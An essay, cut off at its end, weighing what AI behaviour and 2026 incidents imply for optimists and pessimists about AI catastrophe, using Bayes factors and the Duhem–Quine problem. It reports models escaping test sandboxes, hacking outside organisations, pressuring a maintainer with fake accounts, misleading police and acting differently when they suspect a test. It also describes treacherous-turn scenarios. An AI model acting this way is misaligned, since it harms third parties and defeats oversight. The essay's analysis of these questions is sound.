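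But the cookies do little to rule out the plot, because poisoners and generous colleagues both hand out cookies, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. People eat them because they know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. Pessimists deny that anyone has comparable experience of highly capable AI. Unlike a chatbot, the coworker also chose to bake. If an office rejected every applicant who arrived without cookies, a new employee's cookies would be little evidence of their character, though they would not be evidence of poison either. S.K. adds that developers may start training models less for helpfulness and more for success at tasks, in which case the friendliness of today's models would be weaker evidence about their successors.

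Optimists could point to evidence that a model's good behaviours tend to occur together, as they would if they all came from one decent character. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues in reply that a model switches easily between characters. On this view, the machinery that selects the character is what matters, and a consistently good character in one setting does not show which character that machinery would select in another.

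### Models that suspect a test

Tests are supposed to avoid these problems by putting a model in situations that ordinary users seldom create, but they work less well when the model suspects it is being tested. An unsafe model may then hide what it would otherwise do, and a safe model may take more care and avoid doubtful shortcuts. A clean result therefore becomes more probable whether the model is safe or unsafe, but the probability rises more for the unsafe model, so the result is weaker evidence of safety.

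Suppose a safe model passes 95% of tests when it does not suspect it is being tested and 99% when it does, while an unsafe model passes 40% and 95% respectively.

| Share of tests the model suspects | Safe model passes | Unsafe model passes | Factor by which a pass favours "safe" | Factor by which a failure favours "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 12 |
| 50% | 97% | 67.5% | 1.4 | 11 |
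| 96% | 98.8% | 92.8% | 1.07 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 5 |

With these figures, a pass becomes almost worthless as evidence as more models suspect they are being tested, but a failure remains good evidence. Failures also become weaker evidence if a safe model would do things in a simulation that it would never do to real people.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, though no harm resulted.

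Someone could excuse the model by arguing that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the test in simulation and found that the model did often reason this way. But its justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This makes an honest mistake less likely. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

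### The figures from late 2026

Anthropic's next results looked much better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to confine a model. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new model as low. It also acknowledged that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 96% of cases in the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

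Suspicion of being tested could in principle explain the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 when it didn't suspect a test, and never misbehaved when it did, it would need to suspect 92% of the scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. If Mythos 5 also suspected some of its tests, the share would have to be higher. The 96% figure is higher, but it comes from different tests, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it is being tested or act on that possibility.

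Another measure, however, suggests that suspicion of a test explains only part of the drop from 39% to 3.1%. Anthropic also had an investigator with tools for reading models' internal states review transcripts of its behavioural audits. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. If Mythos 5.2 suspected only 43% of the sandbox scenarios, suspicion alone would have reduced the rate from 39% to about 22%, and something else, presumably better training, must explain the rest. Opus 5.5 also did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, at 3.3%, although it scored lower for awareness. The audits and the sandbox tests were different, so neither comparison is conclusive. The 43% is cited in cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), which complains that Anthropic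 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can assign the 3.1% a firm Bayes factor.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. This dispute arose before the release of Mythos 5.2, and it was between a developer and a government tester, not between an optimist and a pessimist about extinction.

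How each camp would read the fall from 39% to 3.1% is inferred here from what its members wrote earlier. Barnett and colleagues already credit patching for the growing obedience of OpenAI's models, and they could credit it for this fall too. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that current methods can train only "nice surface behavior", so they could accept that training caused the whole fall and still deny that it had changed the underlying drives.

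AISI lists the 96% result among signs that the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening. Pessimists had expected something like it. S.K., summarising Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wrote that leading models probably know when they are being tested, and that future ones will probably know whether they could take over. An optimist could answer, though this is again an inference, that a model can suspect a test without being hostile, and that a model that voices its suspicion is at least not hiding it. The principles Anthropic sets for Claude allow it to say that it suspects a test, provided that it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

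Anthropic's broader case for safety also relies partly on lessons from earlier models applying to later ones. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models, partly because of its experience with earlier ones. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from current models will carry over to much more capable ones.

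### Behaviour that would count for both camps

The two sides' arguments nevertheless imply that both should treat some behaviour as evidence for one view over the other. Barnett and colleagues ask for specific evidence of malice and dismiss responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Yudkowsky and Soares want to see how models behave under strange or intense pressure. A model would meet both requirements if, without being prompted to, it pursued a seriously harmful plan over many steps and concealed it, while its reasoning treated the situation as real. Such a finding should raise both sides' estimates of AI risk. Cheating, flattery and offensive role-play fall well short of this standard, because Barnett and colleagues already expect AI to have such faults.

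It is harder to find good behaviour that would reassure both sides. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, it would have to occur where a model with other drives would have acted differently. The situation would need to be unlike anything in training, and the model would need to believe it was real and have a real chance to gain power or stop people from changing the model. A model that repeatedly gave up such chances would provide much better evidence than one that was pleasant in conversations with a billion users. Experiments on models with planted flaws might show how often an unsafe model would also give up these chances. But giving a highly capable model a real chance to seize power would be dangerous, because people might be unable to undo the result if the model took it.

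## Whether views that predict catastrophe also predict warning signs

A warning sign is an observable event before a catastrophe that is more likely if the catastrophe is coming. If harmful AI always caused small disasters before large ones, nobody would need to run a dangerous experiment to find out whether AI is harmful. Some pessimists expect many warning signs and others expect hardly any. Some optimists also expect a run of failures, but they think people will notice and fix each one. A quiet year or a serious accident can therefore be evidence for one of these views and against another, even when both belong to the same camp.

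### Catastrophes that follow good news

The best-known account of a catastrophe without warning is Bostrom's treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which AI gradually comes to control cars, robots and weapons. Accidents happen at first, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic, but they become rarer as the systems improve, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment and find that it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. They release it, and once it is strong enough to win, it attacks "without warning or provocation".

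The AI in this story may have been waiting for a chance to act, but Bostrom also describes one that deceives no one. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it does this by being helpful until it is clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. In both stories, people see a good and improving safety record before the catastrophe. They would see the same record if AI were safe, so the record has a Bayes factor close to 1 between safe AI and AI that leads to catastrophe in either of these ways.

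Yudkowsky expected warning signs, but none that would lead people to act together. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes an experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought the students who stayed put were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, even though it may be weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. He argued that no event would do this for AGI, and that people who wait for one will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case", as quoted in the *October 2017 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

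He thought a careful observer could still see warning signs. In January 2016 he had called the program AlphaGo's 5–0 victory over the European Go champion a sign that little time might remain. He predicted that people would go on disagreeing about such signs. But they would also disagree if the signs meant nothing, so continued disagreement is weak evidence that he was right.

The argument that alignment must work on the first critical try is consistent with any number of earlier failures. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on methods that worked on weaker AI to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. Engineers could find and repair many faults on Earth and still lose the spacecraft. On this view, early failures show that the problem is real, but repairing them is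 little evidence that anyone has solved it.

### Catastrophes that follow smaller failures

Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects AI to improve gradually, so that a crude version of each ability appears before a good one. For example, he has described an AI that can propose improvements to itself and judge them well enough to make progress, but only slowly. If he is right, weak systems should try harmful things and fail before strong systems succeed. He has also put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%, so a person can expect plenty of warning and still be a pessimist. People may misread the warnings, or may understand them and keep building because their competitors do.

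Barnett and colleagues also expect gradual change, but they draw an optimistic conclusion from it. They foresee a long middle stage, which they illustrate with Microsoft, a company that would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. They add that if people engineered their children to be smarter over many generations, the enhanced humans could eventually defeat everyone else, but people would have many chances to notice problems before then. They expect the same chances with AI, and think its most plausible dangers are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on tasks.

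Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if people tried to enslave dragons, it would hardly matter how fast the dragons grew up, because the adults would still roast their captors. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That is a fair answer, but a problem remains. A long middle period gives people time to watch an AI, but what they learn depends on whether an AI that will later be dangerous behaves differently from a safe one during that time. The AI Bostrom describes would do nothing alarming in that period.

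Kraus finds no clear reason in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to expect a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI too powerful to stop. He suggests they may have in mind something like the leap from chimpanzee to human intelligence, but thinks such a leap in AI is far from certain. He also doubts that society would "sleepwalk" into superintelligence. The book's story contains warning signs that nobody recognises. An AI launches cyberattacks that intelligence agencies blame on human hackers, and then starts a plague without anyone suspecting it.

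The table compares what these views imply about failures as AI becomes more capable. The entries for Christiano and for Barnett and colleagues are inferences from their general positions.

| View | While AI is fairly weak | As AI becomes stronger | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn (Bostrom) | Ordinary accidents | Fewer failures | Sudden catastrophe |
| Gradual loss of control (Christiano) | Crude, unsuccessful harmful acts | More serious failures | Catastrophe if people do not respond well |
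| Noticed and fixed (Barnett and colleagues) | Many failures | Each kind becomes rarer after a fix | No catastrophe |

A falling rate of failure is good evidence against a gradual catastrophe, but it doesn't help us decide between Bostrom's view and the optimists' view. More serious failures would be evidence against both.

### What a quiet year is worth

However few signs a person expects, the probabilities must be consistent with each other. Let H be the hypothesis that a catastrophe is coming, and let E be some possible warning sign. H can be true with E or without it, and adding the two cases gives:

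P(H) = P(H if E happens) × P(E) + P(H if E does not happen) × P(not E)

The present estimate is thus the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by the chance of reaching each. The popular name for this rule, conservation of expected evidence, comes from an essay by Yudkowsky. Since P(E) and P(not E) add up to 1, the equation can also take this form:

[P(H if E happens) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H if E does not happen)] × P(not E)

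If the sign would raise the estimate, the left side is positive, so the right side must be positive too, which means that the absence of the sign lowers the estimate. An improbable sign can raise the estimate a lot even though its absence lowers it only slightly.

Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and is watching for an AI that copies itself out of its developer's control. The pessimist thinks this has a 4% chance in a given year if a catastrophe is coming and 0.4% if not, so the overall chance is 1.3%. If it happens, the pessimist's estimate of the risk rises to 77%. If the year passes without it, the estimate falls to 24.3%. The rise is about 76 times as large as the fall, but the fall is about 76 times as likely.

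A pessimist can reasonably call one quiet year almost worthless as evidence, but not a long run of them. If the years are independent given each hypothesis, ten quiet years lower the estimate to 19% and twenty lower it to 14%.

Most pessimists are also unsure which kind of catastrophe to expect. Suppose one pessimist divides the 25% equally between a gradual catastrophe and a sudden one, either of which would come at least twenty years from now. This pessimist thinks a serious failure of control has a 90% chance of happening in any decade before a gradual catastrophe. The chance is 20% per decade if the catastrophe will be sudden or if none is coming, because ordinary mistakes happen in every future.

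| | At first | After one quiet decade | After two quiet decades | After a serious failure in the first decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual catastrophe | 12.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| Sudden catastrophe | 12.5% | 14.0% | 14.3% | 8.7% |
| No catastrophe | 75% | 84.2% | 85.5% | 52.2% |
| Total risk | 25% | 15.8% | 14.5% | 47.8% |

The first quiet decade reduces the total risk by nine points, but the second reduces it by little more than one, because by then the pessimist has nearly ruled out a gradual catastrophe and quiet is no evidence against a sudden one. The total would never fall below about 14.3%, however long the quiet lasted. This follows legitimately from Bayes' rule, provided that the pessimist gave the sudden version that much weight beforehand and accepts the nine-point fall. To an optimist, though, it can look like a retreat to a theory that no observation can count against.

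Seeing a serious failure nearly doubles the estimated total risk but lowers the probability of the sudden version of catastrophe. People who fear a treacherous turn can cite a visible failure as evidence that AI is dangerous, but not as evidence for a treacherous turn.

A lack of reported failures is evidence of lower risk only if somebody would have noticed and reported a failure. If the public heard of just one serious failure in three, a decade without reports would reduce the estimate of total risk from 25% to 22.6% instead of 15.8%.

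### Counting only half of the evidence

Optimists and pessimists can each break the rule in their own way. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, sees a 50% chance of a serious incident this year, and would raise the estimate to 40% if one happened. A year without an incident must then lower the estimate to 10%. A pessimist who instead dismisses the quiet year, on the grounds that a clever AI would avoid detection, is counting only the evidence that would raise the estimate.

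A pessimist who expected the incident would be unlikely to face such a large fall. Suppose they gave the incident a 90% probability and their estimate of the risk started at 25%. If an incident would raise that estimate to 27%, a quiet year would have to lower it to 7%, but a quiet year would be unlikely. The incident would add only two percentage points, so it would give the pessimist little reason to become more worried. Other people may have more reason, because the incident favours the pessimist's account over their own.

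An optimist breaks the rule by citing years without a disaster as evidence of safety while blaming every incident on careless testing. If an optimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, sees an 80% chance of a decade without a serious incident, and would halve the estimate after such a decade, then a decade with a serious incident must triple it to 0.3%. That estimate is still low, but the optimist would have to accept the incident as evidence of danger.

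In print, neither side clearly breaks the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that an AI's insistence that it is friendly is "just not very much evidence", which allows that it could be slight evidence. Barnett and colleagues treat the lack of AIs caught plotting to kill everyone as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, so they must treat a genuine plot as evidence for it. The two sides disagree about how probable the signs are. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory "would most naturally predict" visible plots by now, while Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect weak systems to reveal what strong ones will do. The rule cannot settle this, because it only requires each person's own probabilities to be consistent with one another.

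### A harm event that most forecasters expect

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about a disaster much smaller than extinction, a "major harm event" in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If an event does occur, experts and superforecasters both saw a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives a probability of very roughly 15% to 18% by 2031, so a few more years without such an event would surprise few respondents.

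A major harm event might do little to bring optimists and pessimists together. Superforecasters gave much lower estimates of extinction risk than AI experts in the 2022 tournament, but the superforecasters on this panel consider a major harm event slightly more likely than the experts do. If a person considers an event 70% likely, seeing it happen can multiply their estimate of catastrophe by at most 1.43.

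The likely causes would also leave room for argument. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, then military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate misuse. If a faulty program shut down a power grid and 60 people died, an optimist could reasonably compare it to other industrial accidents, and many pessimists would agree that it revealed little about whether AI will pursue goals of its own.

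The absence of any harm event could be more informative than an event. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10%, accepts the experts' 62% chance of a harm event by 2050, and thinks that chance would be 95% if a catastrophe were coming. An event would raise this person's estimate of catastrophe to 15%, while reaching 2051 without one would lower it to 1.3%. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe would not accept the 95%, and would learn much less from the absence of an event.

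A harm event could also reduce the danger it reveals if it led to protective rules, as some LEAP forecasters expected. Kraus makes a similar point about public alarm, though he notes that Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Anyone who agrees with Kraus on this point should find a long period without such an event worrying. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, gives a contained disaster a 40% chance in the next few years, and thinks the rules it prompted would reduce the risk to 19%. If no such disaster happens, the estimate must rise to 29%.

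### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the argument about warning signs gained real cases. On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, report that OpenAI had asked the models to attempt advanced hacking, with reduced safeguards, in a supposedly "highly isolated" environment. The models attacked Hugging Face for information that would help them with the task. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it had attacked three organisations.

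More disclosures followed, including one about Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in the UK government's hacking test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases, some involving US government websites. Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data access. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) recounts one case in which a Claude model told a police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

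Soares called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot to not make them smarter", and Ortutay and colleagues describe a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had long urged a slowdown. Others took a different warning from it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) addressed the warning to those who defend hospitals, banks and public utilities from hackers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw a gap in AI policy. Her title, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), implies that the attack should not have surprised anyone who was paying attention.

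Sceptics objected to the description of the event. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the real lesson is how self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Their objection affects the likelihoods, because a model might well break out if a company tells it to hack, weakens its safeguards and builds an insecure enclosure, even if no catastrophe is coming. If the pessimist in the table thought such an incident had a 70% chance both in futures without a catastrophe and before a sudden one, it would raise the total risk from 25% to only 28%, compared with 48% under the original figure of 20%.

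More alarmingly, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters, according to Axios, that OpenAI had not noticed its agent's hack, which went on for days. Anthropic called Claude's break-ins misaligned in its September assessment but said, reassuringly, that the models never strayed from the exercise they had been given, never hid evidence and sometimes tried to stop. An AI preparing a treacherous turn would have had good reason to avoid such conspicuous attacks. The incidents fit Christiano's picture better, and also fit the middle stage that Barnett and colleagues described.

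Those two views differ about what should happen next. If Barnett and colleagues are right, developers will learn from the break-ins and later models will do less of this. The October report could still be consistent with their view even though it came after July, because a company that has just found one kind of misbehaviour will search its records for more and may find cases that predate its fixes.

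The response so far gives some support to people who expect warnings to prompt action. IANS reports that Anthropic's October disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems. Stanciuc writes that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and is preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Legal experts have questioned whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, since they happened during tests and the Act exempts research. In the week after the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for a quick release of the company's latest model.

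The attack may have come closer to being a fire alarm than Yudkowsky expected any event to. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) argues that little about it was new, and asks why it caught people's attention when earlier events had not. Part of the reason may be what people learned about one another. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026) defends an open letter on slowing AI down, despite its vague commitments, because it gave everyone at the AI companies common knowledge that their executives approved of such views. A fire alarm likewise creates common knowledge among people sitting in a smoky room. But the attack was a warning about the danger of AI, while Yudkowsky's essay was about the arrival of AGI, and many people who took notice still disagreed about what the danger was.

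The precautions that followed will make the next period without incidents harder to interpret. Anthropic has restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, and the UK's AI Security Institute no longer allows open internet access by default in its hacking tests. These measures take away a model's opportunity to attack outsiders, but they don't necessarily change what it would do if it had one. If 2027 passes without another break-in, optimists and pessimists will both be able to say they expected it.

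## How supporting assumptions protect a view from failed predictions

A general view about AI seldom yields a prediction without added assumptions about timing, what a test measures or how people will respond. When the prediction fails, a person can give up one of these assumptions and keep the view. This is sometimes the right response, though it can look like evasion. Astronomers did this twice in the nineteenth century and were right in one of the two cases.

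### Neptune and Vulcan

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found that it did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravitation implied. To predict its orbit from Newton's laws, they also had to assume which other bodies were pulling on it. A supporting assumption like this, needed to derive a prediction from a core claim, is called an auxiliary hypothesis. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that an unseen planet would explain the irregularities, and a year later observers found Neptune.

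Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced it existed, but there was no such planet. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet, so this time Newton's theory was wrong. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) tells the two stories together because Le Verrier used the same method in both.

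The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment tests a whole group of hypotheses at once. If the prediction fails, at least one of them must be wrong, but the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point from physics to all beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. Some concluded that social pressures must decide which hypotheses scientists give up. Bayesians reply that probability theory shows how much to doubt each hypothesis, even though logic does not identify the faulty one.

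### Dividing the blame

Suppose someone gives a core claim a probability of 80% and a supporting assumption a probability of 50%, and regards the two as independent. They then observe something that is impossible if both are true and has a probability of 50% in every other case.

| | Before | Probability of the observation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core true, auxiliary true | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Core true, auxiliary false | 40% | 0.5 | 66.7% |
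| Core false, auxiliary true | 10% | 0.5 | 16.7% |
| Core false, auxiliary false | 10% | 0.5 | 16.7% |

The probability of the core falls from 80% to 67%, and that of the auxiliary from 50% to 17%. The auxiliary falls further because the observation eliminates the first row, which held four-fifths of the auxiliary's probability but only half of the core's. A person who still believes the core is therefore reasoning correctly, but has to give up the auxiliary, because it is false in every remaining case where the core is true. They cannot bring it back later when it would be useful.

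The result depends on the probabilities chosen. If the auxiliary had started at 95%, the core would have fallen to 17% and the auxiliary only to 79%. The core would also have fallen to 17% if the auxiliary had started at 50% but the observation had only a 5% chance of occurring when the core was true and the auxiliary false. Saving a core claim therefore requires a plausible replacement assumption that would have led people to expect the observation, not just the possibility that some assumption is wrong.

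The predictions of rival theories matter just as much. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, returns to an episode he first analysed in 1979. Astronomers knew that the moon appeared to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implied this, and astronomers counted the result as a triumph for the theory. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, which meant that the same observations conflicted with the theory. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment and gave up the assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

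Dorling gives Newton's theory a prior of 90% and the auxiliary 60%. Adams's correction then lowers the theory to 89.7% and the auxiliary to 0.3%. The theory loses little probability because most of its rivals could not explain the moon's motion either. Dorling assigns only 2% of the rivals' combined probability to theories that would predict such an effect. The rivals' failure matters more than which hypothesis had the higher prior. If the theory begins at 60% and the auxiliary at 90%, the theory still falls only to 56%, while the auxiliary falls to 7%.

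He contrasts this with Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Living standards rose instead. Rival theories could easily account for the rise, so it was strong evidence against Marx's theory no matter which supporting assumption his followers gave up.

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens offered a simpler formula, which Gershman uses to explain why people's beliefs so often survive contrary evidence. If *a* is the probability of the auxiliary given that the core is true, then:

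new probability of the core = old probability × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a × old probability)

With the core at 80% and *a* at 50%, this gives 67%, as in the table. The formula assumes that the observation bears on the core only by showing that the core and the auxiliary are not both true. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this assumption is much stronger than it seems, because it requires the observation to be as probable if the core is false as it is if the core is true and the auxiliary false. That holds in the table but not in the case of the moon, where the formula would reduce the probability of Newton's theory to 78% instead of 89.7%. Strevens had noted that the formula does not cover every case, and Gershman thinks the exceptions are probably rare. They may be common in the AI dispute, because when one camp has to explain away a finding, the other camp often expected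 it.

A series of failures counts against a view more than a single failure does. Suppose the core has a probability of 80% and leads to five failed predictions, each relying on its own new auxiliary with a probability of 50%. Each failure halves the core's odds, which fall from 4:1 to 1:8, a probability of 11%, even though it would have been reasonable to blame the auxiliary each time. But if all five predictions relied on the same mistaken auxiliary, the last four failures would not lower the odds further, because someone who had already given it up would have no reason to find them surprising.

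### Repairs that predict something new

Dorling's method requires probabilities that people rarely write down. He had to guess how nineteenth-century astronomers would have bet, so his figures show only that their reaction could have been rational. Hartmann (2024) doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who preferred to judge a series of theories by its history.

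Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, judges a series of theories by what each new version adds. A series is theoretically progressive if each version predicts a fact nobody expected, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. Lakatos calls a series progressive if it is both and degenerating otherwise. To reconcile Newton's theory with the orbit of Uranus, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and predicted its position, and the planet was found there. They tried the same repair for Mercury, but the planet they proposed did not exist.

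According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos called the central claims that scientists refuse to give up the "hard core" and the supporting assumptions around them a "protective belt". He did not object to the belt itself, since Newtonians had one too. He criticized Marxists for devising their supporting assumptions after the event. For example, they explained why the first socialist revolution had happened in backward Russia only after it had happened.

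Gershman describes an ad hoc hypothesis, in Bayesian terms, as one that has a low prior and makes the observation very probable. An assumption designed to fit a result will fit it whether or not the assumption is true, so the fit is no reason to consider it more probable. A correct new prediction is a reason to do so if rival views made the outcome less probable.

The test can take a long time to produce a result. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the earth goes round the sun, which meant that the nearer stars would appear to shift during the year, but nobody detected a shift until 1838. Until then, astronomers who kept the theory had to assume, correctly, that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even a degenerating series can recover, so the test shows how a view is doing now but cannot finally refute it. People who must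 decide whether to build more powerful AI have much less time than the astronomers did.

### Language models that did what people meant

Early arguments for pessimism often featured a machine that followed its instructions but missed their point. In one essay, Yudkowsky imagined a wish-granting device that, when asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, moves her away from it without keeping her safe. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. By contrast, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, usually did what people meant.

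Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should lead Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger to consider alignment easier than they had thought. He distinguished the task of producing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the task of making an AI care about what the function favours. Barnett granted that MIRI had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and that GPT-4 did not solve the second task. But he thought that MIRI had presented both tasks as hard, and that GPT-4 had come close to solving the first, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

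Yudkowsky replied in a comment that he had always expected a superintelligence to be able to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human wishes was a problem because developers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and an AI can know what people want without wanting it too. Another critic pointed out that people could always have phoned a stranger to ask what was good, and nobody would call that progress on alignment. One of Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger could not keep up with a superintelligence, whereas developers might build a language model's understanding into the AI itself.

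Before GPT-4, MIRI had already stated Yudkowsky's main assumption, that understanding is not the same as caring. It wrote in its technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, that an AI clever enough to work out its makers' goals would not necessarily pursue them. But Soares had also written in 2016 that safely extracting human preferences from a model of a person "would be no easy task". MIRI's writers had argued from both difficulties, and after GPT-4 the second looked smaller.

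They also seem to have been wrong about timing. Barnett guesses that they expected AI to master language only just before it reached AGI, too late for its understanding to help with alignment. He quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's who acknowledged that the two of them had not predicted such skill with language so early, and who called this "an update to some of our models of AI". The colleague openly admitted that a supporting assumption had failed, but he did not say that this made alignment look any easier.

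Much of the exchange concerned what MIRI had meant years before. Barnett says that MIRI's current arguments matter far more than any old mistakes, but the old texts do affect how far a pessimist should have moved. A pessimist might have been 80% sure that aligning a superintelligence is very hard. An auxiliary hypothesis might be that this difficulty would already show in earlier AI as a failure to grasp what people mean. By Strevens's formula, seeing GPT-4 should have lowered the pessimist's confidence to 78% if they had given the auxiliary hypothesis a 10% probability, to 67% if they had given it 50%, and to 17% if they had given it 95%. The fall should be larger still if GPT-4's good sense was more probable on the optimists' view than on the pessimists' revised view. People can easily believe afterwards that they never relied on the assumption, and the only way to check is to look at what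 they wrote earlier. MIRI's record is mixed enough to justify some loss of confidence, but not a very large one.

Unlike the broom example, the revised view implies that an AI may understand perfectly well what its users want and still do something else. Later models have behaved this way, for instance when ChatGPT encouraged delusions after explaining that nobody should. By Lakatos's test, this gives the pessimists some credit, but only a limited amount, because the human-like drives that Barnett and his co-authors propose could also produce such faults. Yudkowsky also remarks that the path to superintelligence is harder to predict than its end. That may be true, but it only explains why he did not foresee GPT-4 and adds no new prediction.

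Barnett's optimistic conclusion also depends on a supporting assumption. In a separate post, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepts that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality without caring about it, and that its good behaviour does not immediately show that smarter AI will be easy to align. He still regards that behaviour as significant evidence, partly because he thinks people can usually evaluate work more easily than they can produce it. If a superintelligence misbehaved, he could give up that assumption and still believe that GPT-4 had been well aligned.

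### Early milestones and slow adoption

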